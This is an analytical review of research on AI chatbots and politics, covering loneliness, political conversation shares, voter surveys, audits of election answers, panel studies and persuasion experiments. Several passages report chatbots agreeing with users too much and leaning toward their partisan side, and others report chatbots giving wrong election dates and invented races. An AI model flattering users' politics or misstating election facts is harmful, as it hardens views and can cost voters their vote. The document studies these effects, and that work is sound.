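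Among companion users, 59% agreed strongly or somewhat that "AI gives me the support I need". Asked about their relationship with the chatbot, 31% called it a friend, 53% said it was not one, and 15% chose "it's more complicated than that". Those who called it a friend make up about 8% of adult internet users.

Most companion users (59%) said they would rather have a conversation with friends or family, while 11% preferred AI and 27% valued both about equally. Thirty-nine percent had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, and 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. Only 11% had used one to explore who or what to vote for.

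### How a chatbot differs from a media figure

A chatbot replies to what the user types, unlike the performers Horton and Wohl wrote about, who only seemed to respond to their audience. Many chatbots can also remember earlier conversations and adapt to the person.

The bond is also one-sided because the user has nobody to look after in return. One respondent in the Elon survey wrote that giving to others is an important part of real relationships and that a chatbot gains nothing from what a user gives.

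*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people who had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Interviewees valued personalised and emotionally fitting replies, as well as constant availability and endless patience, which no friend could offer. Some were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities. People also confided in ChatGPT and got writing help from Replika, so a study that recruits only users of companion apps will miss some attachment. Because the participants were recruited for their heavy use, their answers do not show how common such feelings are.

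These differences affect how much of the older evidence applies to chatbots. The studies of television characters depend on viewers meeting someone from a group they know little about. A chatbot belongs to no such group, although it can play a character who does. The creator trial is more relevant because it suggests that a trusted source can change political views over several months. But the progressive creators all leaned the same way, whereas a chatbot's answers can lean differently for different users. Experiments that vary a chatbot's warmth, which a later section covers, can test whether warmer chatbots have more influence.

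### Loneliness and political participation

Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships are too few or not good enough, and people can feel it even when they are with others. Langenkamp's *Lonely Hearts, Empty Booths?* (2021) cites research in which social activity and close friends accounted for only about 11% of the variation in loneliness.

Langenkamp compared national surveys of 1,641 people in Germany and 1,431 in the Netherlands. For each standard deviation of additional loneliness, Germans were 4.1% less likely to say they had voted in the last national election, and Dutch people 1.7% less likely. These figures are adjusted for age, education, health, household size, club membership and how often people met friends. Lonely people were also less likely to see voting as a civic duty, which accounted for a little under a quarter of the link between loneliness and voting. In the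 German data, they were no less interested in politics or attached to a party than other people.

The surveys cannot show that loneliness caused people not to vote. The German survey measured loneliness about six months after the election. The Dutch survey measured it four months before, so not voting is unlikely to have made people lonely, but something else, such as depression, could still explain both loneliness and not voting. The surveys also included few non-voters, 214 in Germany and 133 in the Netherlands, and relied on people's own reports of whether they voted.

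The *Loneliness Barometer 2024*, from Germany's Federal Ministry for Family Affairs, also reports that lonely people are less likely to vote or volunteer. A Duke University dissertation, *Three Essays on the Political Consequences of Loneliness*, used British panel data and found that persistently lonely people were about three percentage points less likely to vote. They were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less strongly that the political system responds to people like them. The dissertation treats this kind of loneliness as a lasting trait, so its estimate is weak evidence of what would happen if a chatbot made someone lonelier for a few months.

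In a separate study, Langenkamp used European survey data to examine how loneliness relates to voting, petitions, contacting politicians, membership of political organisations and demonstrations. Lonelier people mostly participated less, but there was mixed evidence that they did more of some activities, depending on how much social contact the activity offered. A lonely person may have more reason to join a march, which offers company, than to vote. Langenkamp and Stepanova (2024) also found that lonely people and socially isolated people report quite different social and civic behaviour, so surveys that don't distinguish between them may give misleading results for both.

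The evidence on support for populist parties is even less certain. Langenkamp and Bienstman (2022), in *Populism and Layers of Social Belonging*, describe the evidence on social belonging and populist voting as ambiguous and underexplored, although commentators often attribute support for these parties to people who feel left out.

### From attachment to political withdrawal

People often combine these findings into a worry that users become attached to a chatbot, that the attachment makes them lonelier, and that lonelier people withdraw from politics. The Elon survey and the interviews with heavy users support the claim that many people become attached, though both rely on self-reports.

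The step from attachment to loneliness has the least support. In the Elon survey, 38% of companion users said they sometimes chatted with AI just to feel less alone, and 7% said their chatbot at times made them feel lonely. Some users may have slowly become lonelier without noticing, but the answers are equally consistent with lonely people seeking out chatbots and getting some relief. Telling these possibilities apart requires following people over time, which a 12-month study of AI companionship and loneliness set out to do (covered two sections below).

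In several countries, lonelier people are modestly less likely to vote, but this is only a correlation. If heavy companion use raised loneliness by 0.1 SD (an invented figure) and Langenkamp's whole German estimate were causal, turnout among those users would fall by about 0.4%. That is close to the size of the gain from Facebook's 2010 voting message, and a trial with a few thousand chatbot users would almost certainly miss an effect that small.

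Chatbot use could also reduce participation without making anyone lonelier, as British broadband seems to have done. It could also make people less lonely without increasing participation, since a chatbot may comfort them without giving them more contact with others. In the Dutch data, people who belonged to a club or association were 5.1% more likely to report voting than non-members who were equally lonely. If users feel less lonely but stop going to their clubs, turnout could still fall.

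## What people ask chatbots about politics, and what they are told

Displacement can happen even if a user never mentions politics to a chatbot, but persuasion requires political conversations. Public datasets and company records now give a rough idea of how common these conversations are, and surveys and audits cover who has them and what answers the chatbots give.

### Political conversations in public datasets

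Zu used two language models to label the users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. A conversation counted as political if at least one message dealt with government or public power, including elections, courts, wars, complaints to an agency and questions about a benefit. By this definition, 3.9% of conversations were political. Zu checked the labels against 3,000 hand-labelled messages. The main model missed 8% of the political messages and wrongly labelled 21% of the others as political, so the 3.9% is more likely too high than too low.

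The share varied a great deal between the three datasets.

| Dataset | How conversations got into it | Conversations | Political | Political conversations in which the user takes a stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People used a free ChatGPT service after agreeing to the release of their chats | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | People tried out or compared models on a free public site after accepting its terms | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
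| ShareChat | Users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude made links to their chats public | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% |

ShareChat's figure is most likely high because people choose which conversations to publish, and they would probably rather share an argument about immigration than a request to reformat a spreadsheet. Conversation length does not explain the gap, since among conversations with a single user message, 16.3% were political in ShareChat and 2.6% in WildChat. ShareChat users also took a stance more often, even after Zu adjusted for topic, language and length.

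WildChat and LMSYS-Chat are closer to ordinary use, but their users had to find a free public site and let it keep their messages. Someone with a sensitive question about their immigration status may well have asked it elsewhere.

Most political requests were practical. About 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 12% for help with a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument. In WildChat, elections and voting accounted for 4.8% of political conversations, or about 0.16% of all conversations. Government services accounted for nearly four times as many conversations.

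Across the three datasets, users took a stance in about 12% of political conversations, or fewer than one in 200 conversations overall. This limits how often chatbots could harden users' views by agreeing with them, because a chatbot can only agree with an opinion that the user has stated or that it can infer. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might infer the user's politics even when the user doesn't state them.

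Politics was more common in longer conversations. In WildChat, the share rose to 12.4% among conversations with eleven or more user messages, partly because each extra message is another chance for politics to come up. The share also varied by region, from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. Zu suggests that chatbots may fill gaps where reliable political information is scarce, but notes that where few people have access to chatbots, those who do may be unusually interested in politics.

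For comparison, Zu cites Meta's estimates that politics made up about 6% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020 and, in a later analysis, less than 3%. The proportions are similar, but Facebook showed political posts to people who had not asked for them, whereas chatbot users usually raise the subject themselves.

### The night of the 2024 result

Political opinions appear in these conversations in bursts. Zu compared WildChat conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press called the US presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November 2024. Of the three datasets, only WildChat records both time and approximate location.

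The share of conversations about politics rose by 3.9 percentage points among US users and by 1.0 point elsewhere. Among Americans' political conversations, the share in which the user took a stance rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. The stances also became more extreme and more hostile, with hostility rising by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 3. Zu found no comparable change outside the United States. Stance-taking rose just as much in political conversations about topics other than the election.

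The estimates hardly changed when Zu used data from one week or six weeks on either side of the call. They shrank sharply when Zu moved the dividing line six hours later but not six hours earlier, perhaps because the result was becoming clear before the official call.

None of this shows that chatbots made anyone more extreme. Zu analysed only what users wrote and did not track individuals from day to day. Angrier people may have used the service that night, or the same people may have been in a different mood. The finding is more useful for timing research, since a trial in a quiet month would include fewer conversations in which users argue for a side.

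### Claude during the 2026 midterms

Anthropic, which makes Claude, can analyse private conversations that never reach a public dataset. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published in October 2026, it analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. That figure is very uncertain, because 0.01% of 250,000 is just 25 conversations.

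Anthropic's research tool uses Claude itself to label the data. According to the company, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the results and controls how they are produced.

Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), a separate analysis of Anthropic's published data, gives a much lower political share of about 0.5% of US conversations in April and May 2026, roughly the same as home furnishing. The figure is lower mostly because Free Systems counted conversations mainly about "politics and public record", while the October analysis counted any that touched on a much wider range of subjects.

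Free Systems also compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. The primaries raised the share of conversations that were about politics by about 20%. Nearly half of political conversations led to an explanation, and only 3% to advice or a recommendation.

On Election Day 2026, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the October share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Before the 2024 election, election-related activity peaked at just over 1% of use across Anthropic's products, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*.

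Most people in 2026 still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. For judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh the options or choose for them. Voters often know little about these contests, many of which have no party labels on the ballot to guide them. If chatbots sway votes through advice, they are most likely to do so in these contests, and polls of the main races would miss it.

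### Surveys of voters

Surveys produce much larger percentages because they count people. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The paper describes this as use in the week before the election, but the survey question covered the previous four weeks. When another question asked which sources people had used to follow politics, only 9% chose AI chatbots.

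In one survey, 40% of people who reported getting political information from a chatbot said it had affected how likely they were to vote, and most of those said it had made them more likely. People often misjudge what influenced them, and the survey had no comparison group.

Later surveys have used quite different questions. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) covers chatbot use for election information, while Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 US adults about using chatbots to learn about politics in general. For Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the pollster Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters what they planned to do. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people in Scotland in the week before the May 2026 parliamentary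 election.

| Survey | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | UK adults, July 2024 | 13% had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the past four weeks |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 2026 | 8% used chatbots for election information |
| Caucus AI | US registered voters, May 2026 | 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates |
| Verasight | US adults, April 2026 | 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics |
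| Luxton and colleagues | People in Scotland, May 2026 | 71% never used chatbots for election purposes; 7% had used one to help decide their vote |

Younger people are more likely to use chatbots for politics. In the Scottish survey, 13% of those aged 16 to 24 had used one to help decide their vote. In the Change Research poll, 21% of voters under 35 planned to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. Undecided voters were less likely to plan on using one (9%) than people who already supported a party.

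People who use chatbots do not always trust them. In Scotland, only 13% of people thought AI's political information was very or completely accurate. People under 35 used AI the most but were also the most likely to call it biased. In the Verasight poll, 63% of Americans were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

Many people also read AI-written political information without opening a chatbot, and records of chatbot conversations don't include this reading. In the Change Research poll, 62% planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often puts an AI summary above the results. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 60% of US adults read such summaries.

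### How 0.5% of conversations can reach millions of people

A topic can make up a tiny share of conversations and still reach many people, because each person has many conversations. Zu cites OpenAI's figures for July 2025, when about 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 messages each. Assuming an average of four messages per conversation, the average user has about 26 conversations in four weeks.

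If each of those 26 conversations had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, which was Claude's share in October 2026, the chance that none of them would be is 0.9949^26, or about 88%. The other 12% of users would have at least one. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, so that is about 6% of all adults. The same calculation works for the other shares.

| Subject | Share of conversations | Users with at least one in four weeks | Share of all US adults |
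|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | 79% | 39% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 12% | 6% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The 6% result for elections is close to the 8% in the Pew survey. The calculation is crude because it combines ChatGPT's message counts with the topics of Claude conversations and assumes that everyone is equally likely to discuss politics. If everyone who discussed elections did so three times, the 6% would fall to about 2%. On the other hand, the October share understates how often people discuss elections in the last days of a campaign.

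The row on voting advice is much further from the surveys, at 0.1% of adults compared with the 7% of people in Scotland who said a chatbot had helped them decide. Part of the gap probably comes from what counts as help. A voter who asks where three candidates stand on housing and then picks one has used a chatbot to decide without asking it whom to choose. Still, 0.1% of US adults is a few hundred thousand people, enough for reporters to find examples for stories such as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

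If heavy users' conversations are as political as everyone else's, they would get political answers far more often than other users. Someone who has ten conversations a day has 280 in four weeks, which would give them a 76% chance of at least one about elections. It is unclear whether heavy users' conversations are as political, since a person who uses a chatbot all day for programming or companionship may never mention politics.

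### What chatbots tell voters

Many audits of chatbots' political answers send questions to the underlying model through an interface for programmers, which bypasses the instructions, tools and memory of the product the public uses. The Algorithms+Elections Project therefore ran its audit through people's own ChatGPT accounts. It recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races, and collected answers from 31 October to 3 November 2026.

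Each participant installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT words its answers a little differently each time, so the two answers without memory show how much variation to expect by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told whether memory had been on.

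With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD toward the participant's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale. The SD here measures variation among the answers, so the figure is not comparable with a shift in people's opinions. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone did not differ much. The judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice, such as whom to support if one cares most about the cost of living.

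Democrats and Republicans received answers that leaned toward their own side, which fits the hardening claim. The slant is small in any single answer, and the audit did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind. The audit may also understate the effect of personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and general location even with memory off. In addition, political scientists wrote the questions, and a committed partisan might phrase them in a way that invites agreement. The project describes the results as preliminary.

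Factual errors may do more harm than a slight political slant, especially to turnout. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* describes an audit before the May 2026 Scottish election in which chatbots answered 34% of election questions incorrectly. They confused candidates, misstated the identification rules and gave the wrong election date. A voter who believes the wrong date may miss the election, which is the opposite of what the assistance claim predicts.

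American audits found similar weaknesses. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions and found their answers incomplete and inconsistent, although accuracy was improving. States United also found that, across nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026, the systems directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a *Washington Post* test from October 2026 in which chatbots invented races and misidentified candidates.

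*The 2026 Midterms*, by Finn, Bell and colleagues, found that AI answers tend to concentrate on national politics and can include invented details. This is a particular problem in local contests, where voters are more inclined to let a chatbot choose for them and have fewer other sources to check its answers against. Chatbots have done better on national issues. In a UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, covered in a later section, they improved people's political knowledge about as much as web searches did.

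### Do chatbots pull people toward the centre?

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch published a simulation suggesting that chatbots pull people toward the political centre. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, says the simulation inspired a similar argument. Kotran argues that social media platforms reward whatever holds attention, while a chatbot answers the question the user asked. Kotran adds that AI companies build their models mainly for business customers such as lawyers and bankers, who need accurate answers. On this argument, people who use chatbots in place of a social media feed should get better information and see less from the political fringe.

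A simulation can explore which way chatbots might push people, but not how much real people believe or remember. Kotran's argument also depends on what chatbot use replaces. In the Change Research poll, 53% of voters planned to learn about candidates from social media, 62% from friends, family or colleagues, and 68% from news articles. Chatbot use may moderate someone's views if it replaces a hostile social media feed, but it could remove a moderating influence if it replaces conversations with a colleague who votes the other way.

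A simulation that starts every conversation afresh would also miss the personalised slant toward the user's own side that the Princeton audit found. That slant was small, however, and an answer that leans slightly toward a strong partisan's side can still be more moderate than the partisan.

The political position of a chatbot's answers also matters. If two voters place themselves at 20 and 80 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), and each moves a tenth of the way toward a chatbot whose answers sit at 45, they end up at 22.5 and 76.5. The gap between them narrows from 60 points to 54, which looks like moderation, but their average also moves slightly left, from 50 to 49.5. A chatbot can therefore bring voters closer together while shifting their average position, and a study that reports only the gap will miss that shift.

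A chatbot's political centre can also shift, as Grok's behaviour in May 2025 suggests, and a simulation describes models only as they were when it was run. This is one reason some researchers want to monitor chatbots' answers continuously.

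## Surveys that compare users with non-users

Conversation records show what people ask chatbots, but not whether those people go on to vote or change their minds. Surveys can cover both chatbot use and politics, but no published study appears to have asked the same people more than once about both their chatbot use and their political opinions or behaviour. The studies that follow people over time measure loneliness, well-being or the language of social media posts.

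### Political participation and trust

The most specific estimate comes from a survey of 317 university students in China, reported in *To participate or not to participate?* Students who used AI more said they were more willing to take part in politics online, with a coefficient of 0.265 after adjustment for characteristics such as gender, grades and family finances. If the coefficient is standardised, a student one standard deviation higher on AI use was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on willingness.

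That figure is weak evidence about chatbots. The researchers surveyed whichever students were convenient to reach, dropped those who had never used AI, and counted social media recommendation feeds as AI. Their measure of AI use also included how often students used AI for political activities, so some of the correlation comes from the measure itself. Two of the estimates of AI use's indirect effects through students' attitudes and social pressure lie outside their own published confidence intervals (the ranges of values compatible with the data), which suggests a reporting error. The survey covered political efficacy, the belief that one can influence politics, only as part of a broader measure of how manageable participation seems.

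Other surveys address parts of the question. *When Trust in AI Mediates* (Nah, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined how AI news use was related to public discussion and civic participation in a nationwide survey of 1,252 people, but using AI for news differs from relying on a chatbot. *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption* (Chen, Deng and Ahmed, 2026) found that frequent ChatGPT users trusted it more as a source of political information, perhaps because people use what they already trust. *Hey ChatGPT, Should I Vote or Abstain?* (Hoffmann) studies turnout using a representative survey of 1,200 people in Germany from January 2026. Hoffmann argues that chatbots could raise turnout by making political information easier to get, but acknowledges that there is little research on whether they do.

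*Generative AI Generating Concerns* (Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a political panel. It followed Dutch citizens through three survey rounds around the 2024 European elections, but it examined their concern about AI-generated disinformation and did not test whether using a chatbot changed the respondents. None of these surveys compares users with non-users on tolerance of disagreement or affective polarization.

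Selection could distort a comparison of turnout in either direction. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans under 50 were the most likely to use chatbots. Younger people tend to vote less, so chatbot users would probably have lower turnout than non-users even if chatbots had no effect on voting. But users who discuss politics with chatbots are probably unusually engaged in it, as Velez and colleagues point out, and so more likely to vote.

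Party differences also depend on the kind of use. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found a lasting gap in AI use at work, with Democrats using it more. But Shin (2026), in *Where Americans get and trust political information*, analysed an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans and found that 19% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 33% of companion users were Democrats and 32% were Republicans. A survey that asks only how often people use AI will mix these groups together.

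### A gap produced by selection alone

In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 people are lonely. Half of the lonely people are heavy chatbot users, compared with a sixth of the rest. Turnout is 50% among the lonely and 70% among everyone else, and chatbots have no effect on whether anyone votes.

| Group | People | Heavy users | Heavy users who vote | Other people | Other people who vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
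| Lonely | 400 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 600 | 100 | 70 | 500 | 350 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 170 (57%) | 700 | 450 (64%) |

About 57% of heavy users vote, compared with about 64% of others. The gap, which is nearly 8 points before rounding, arises only because two thirds of the heavy users are lonely, compared with two sevenths of the others. If the researchers know who is lonely, they can compare heavy users with others separately among lonely people and among people who are not lonely, and the gap disappears.

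In practice, researchers have only an imperfect questionnaire to measure loneliness. Suppose a fifth of lonely people answer as though they were not lonely, and a fifth of the others answer as though they were. Among people who appear lonely, 52% of heavy users and 58% of others would then vote. Among people who don't appear lonely, 63% of heavy users and 68% of others would. Adjusting for loneliness would remove only about a third of the false gap, and a researcher could easily mistake the remaining 5 or 6 points for an effect of chatbots.

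Errors in measuring chatbot use add to the problem. *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* avoids some of them by combining survey answers with web-tracking data, which record visits to ChatGPT without relying on people's memory. This makes the measure of use more accurate but does not reduce selection bias.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers often analyse a panel study by splitting each answer into the person's usual level and the departure from it in that round. Suppose a man always rates his isolation at 4 out of 5, and a woman who usually answers 1 answers 3 this time. He feels more isolated than she does, but only she feels more isolated than usual. Stable differences between people, such as temperament or upbringing, affect the usual level, so they drop out when researchers compare the departures.

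Researchers can then check whether a departure in chatbot use predicts a later departure in loneliness, or the reverse. This takes two equations, in which every quantity is a departure from the person's own usual level:

- loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × chatbot use last time + other influences
- chatbot use now = c × chatbot use last time + d × loneliness last time + other influences

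If b is above zero, people tend to become lonelier after using a chatbot more than usual. If d is above zero, they tend to use a chatbot more after becoming lonelier, and both can be true at once.

In the invented example, a panel survey that also covered an election before chatbots existed would correctly show no effect. If the same people were lonely at both elections, the 300 future heavy users would have voted at 57% in the earlier one too.

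A cause that changes between survey rounds, such as a breakup, can still bias these models' estimates. Surveys four months apart would also miss an effect that appears within a week and fades within a month.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) studied adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months to test whether social use of chatbots predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts social use. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the 2,149 participants could answer up to four surveys, each covering the previous four months. In each survey, they reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship, regular social conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so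 in each round, and average use barely changed over the year.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey round tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had increased tended to feel more isolated in the following round. But they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

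In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that a general sense of connection is more stable than a feeling of isolation, so one would not expect chatbot use to change it. The result for isolation could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

The study's surveys also covered events such as breakups, moves and new relationships, which partly addresses the problem of causes that change over time. According to Hedrih, none of these events predicted a later increase in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link. Other changes, such as illness or depression, might still explain it. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and if those who became less lonely were more likely to drop out, the remaining answers would overstate loneliness.

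The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is the better supported of the two, because it appeared with both measures. It means that one-time surveys will tend to make companion chatbots look more harmful than they are. The study did not cover politics, and the link between loneliness and lower turnout is only a correlation.

An average effect can also hide opposite effects. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a three-round study based on this possibility. Support from a chatbot may comfort lonely students, but it may also make conversations with real people more uncomfortable and so leave them lonelier later.

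### What users report about their own lives

A simpler approach is to ask people how chatbots have affected them, but the answers are unstable. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), 16% of US adults said that chatbots had worsened their sense of social connection and 10% said they had improved it. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 5% said that chatbots had made their loneliness worse and 10% said better. Each poll had about 500 respondents. The share who said they had never used a chatbot was 26% in one and 40% in the other, which is well beyond either poll's margin of error. Small differences in reported harm are weak evidence when the same firm's estimates of basic use vary that much within a month.

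Stanford University researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to invented characters, to study companion use. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the results appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Users with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main use (coefficient −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to −0.01). Those who named companionship reported lower well-being (−0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25). This association was stronger among people who chatted intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

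The Stanford study compares users with other users at one point in time, so it cannot show whether they were unhappy before they started using chatbots. The number of people counted as companionship users also depends on the question asked. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that fewer than 12% of users (at most about 135 people) named companionship as their main motive, but about half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

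By contrast, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which AI companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. The two studies' results may differ because of culture, the services people used, or who chose to use them.

### Replika users before and after

Researchers can use old social media posts to study people before they started using a chatbot, without relying on those people's memories. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, searched Reddit forums about Replika, a companion app, for people who wrote phrases such as "my Replika". They found 3,451 users and collected everything each had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

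They compared Replika users with people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI assistants. They estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user from their earlier characteristics, and compared people with similar probabilities. They then subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences.

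Replika users came to write more about other people and express more grief, but their posts also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In separate interviews, 18 users of AI companions described getting emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations, but also relying on the companions too much and withdrawing from other people.

The study's main weakness is that it dates use from a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come months after they first used the app, so some of the "before" year may already include its effects. Someone who installs Replika after a death in the family would write more about grief anyway, and matching on earlier posts cannot account for such a recent loss. Joining a forum where people discuss their feelings may also change what a person writes. The study is stronger evidence that people start using companion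 apps at difficult times than that the apps cause the difficulty.

### Political discussion before and after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, applied difference-in-differences to politics. They collected 6.88 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The data cover three months on either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and, for comparison, the same months a year earlier.

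They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with the phrases that each party's members used in Congress. Republicans, for example, tend to prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". They classified commenters as liberal, neutral or conservative by their average score between June and the start of December 2021.

After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal authors moved 0.0030 further left than in the comparison year, and those by conservative authors moved 0.0026 further right. Comments by neutral authors hardly moved. Wang and colleagues equate these shifts with moving the median liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The published coefficients suggest an explanation other than hardening. Adding them up gives each group's average score relative to autumn 2021, where a positive number means more conservative.

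| Period | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 to February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September to November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022 to February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Neither group became noticeably more extreme after ChatGPT's release. The estimated polarization comes almost entirely from the previous winter, when both groups moved toward the centre, and the way Wang and colleagues classified commenters could have produced that movement. Some people would have counted as liberal only because they wrote a few liberal-sounding comments in the second half of 2021. Their later comments would look more moderate regardless of politics, an effect called regression to the mean. This effect had largely ended by autumn 2022. Subtracting the first year's drift from the second year's small change then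 makes it look as though ChatGPT pushed people apart.

The estimated effect was about four times as large among infrequent commenters, which Wang and colleagues attribute to heavier ChatGPT use. But averages based on a few comments are noisier, so regression to the mean would also be strongest in this group. They found no false polarization when they repeated the analysis with other release dates, but that does not rule out regression to the mean. A better check would classify commenters by what they wrote before either comparison period began.

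Wang and colleagues' evidence on sycophancy does not depend on the comparison year. They used software to identify comments that ChatGPT had probably written, and found that these replies leaned toward the politics of the post they answered more than human replies did. But they measured political leaning by vocabulary, so a reply that repeats a post's wording can appear to agree with it. For example, a reply that used the phrase "death tax" while arguing against abolishing the tax would count as conservative. They also acknowledge that they did not observe ChatGPT use directly.

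Comments became slightly less hostile after ChatGPT's release, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a fall in affective polarization. The fall was about three times as large among frequent commenters, whom they consider least likely to have used ChatGPT. The months before the release included the campaign for the November 2022 midterm elections, while the comparison year had no national election, so hostility may have fallen because the election was over.

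## Experiments with a single conversation

People who choose to use chatbots may already differ from people who don't, so differences between the two groups may not be caused by chatbots. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who talks to a chatbot about politics. Most experiments on political opinion consist of one text conversation lasting five to fifteen minutes.

### The standard design

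Researchers pay adults from an online panel to take part. Each participant first rates their agreement with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to one of two conversations. In the treatment group, the chatbot has hidden instructions to argue for a particular side. The control group chats with a similar chatbot about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) or travel in *DeliberationBench* (2026). Everyone then rates the statement again, and some researchers invite people back weeks later to rate it a third time. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation.

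What participants know about the chatbot can change the result. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before the conversation made participants harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting misconceptions about economics with people who saw it as politically biased.

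### How far one conversation moves opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest set of these experiments. They collected 76,977 responses from about 42,000 UK adults, covering 707 political issues and 19 language models (the systems that produce a chatbot's replies). Conversations lasted an average of seven rounds and nine minutes, and moved opinion an average of 9.4 points toward the side the chatbot argued for.

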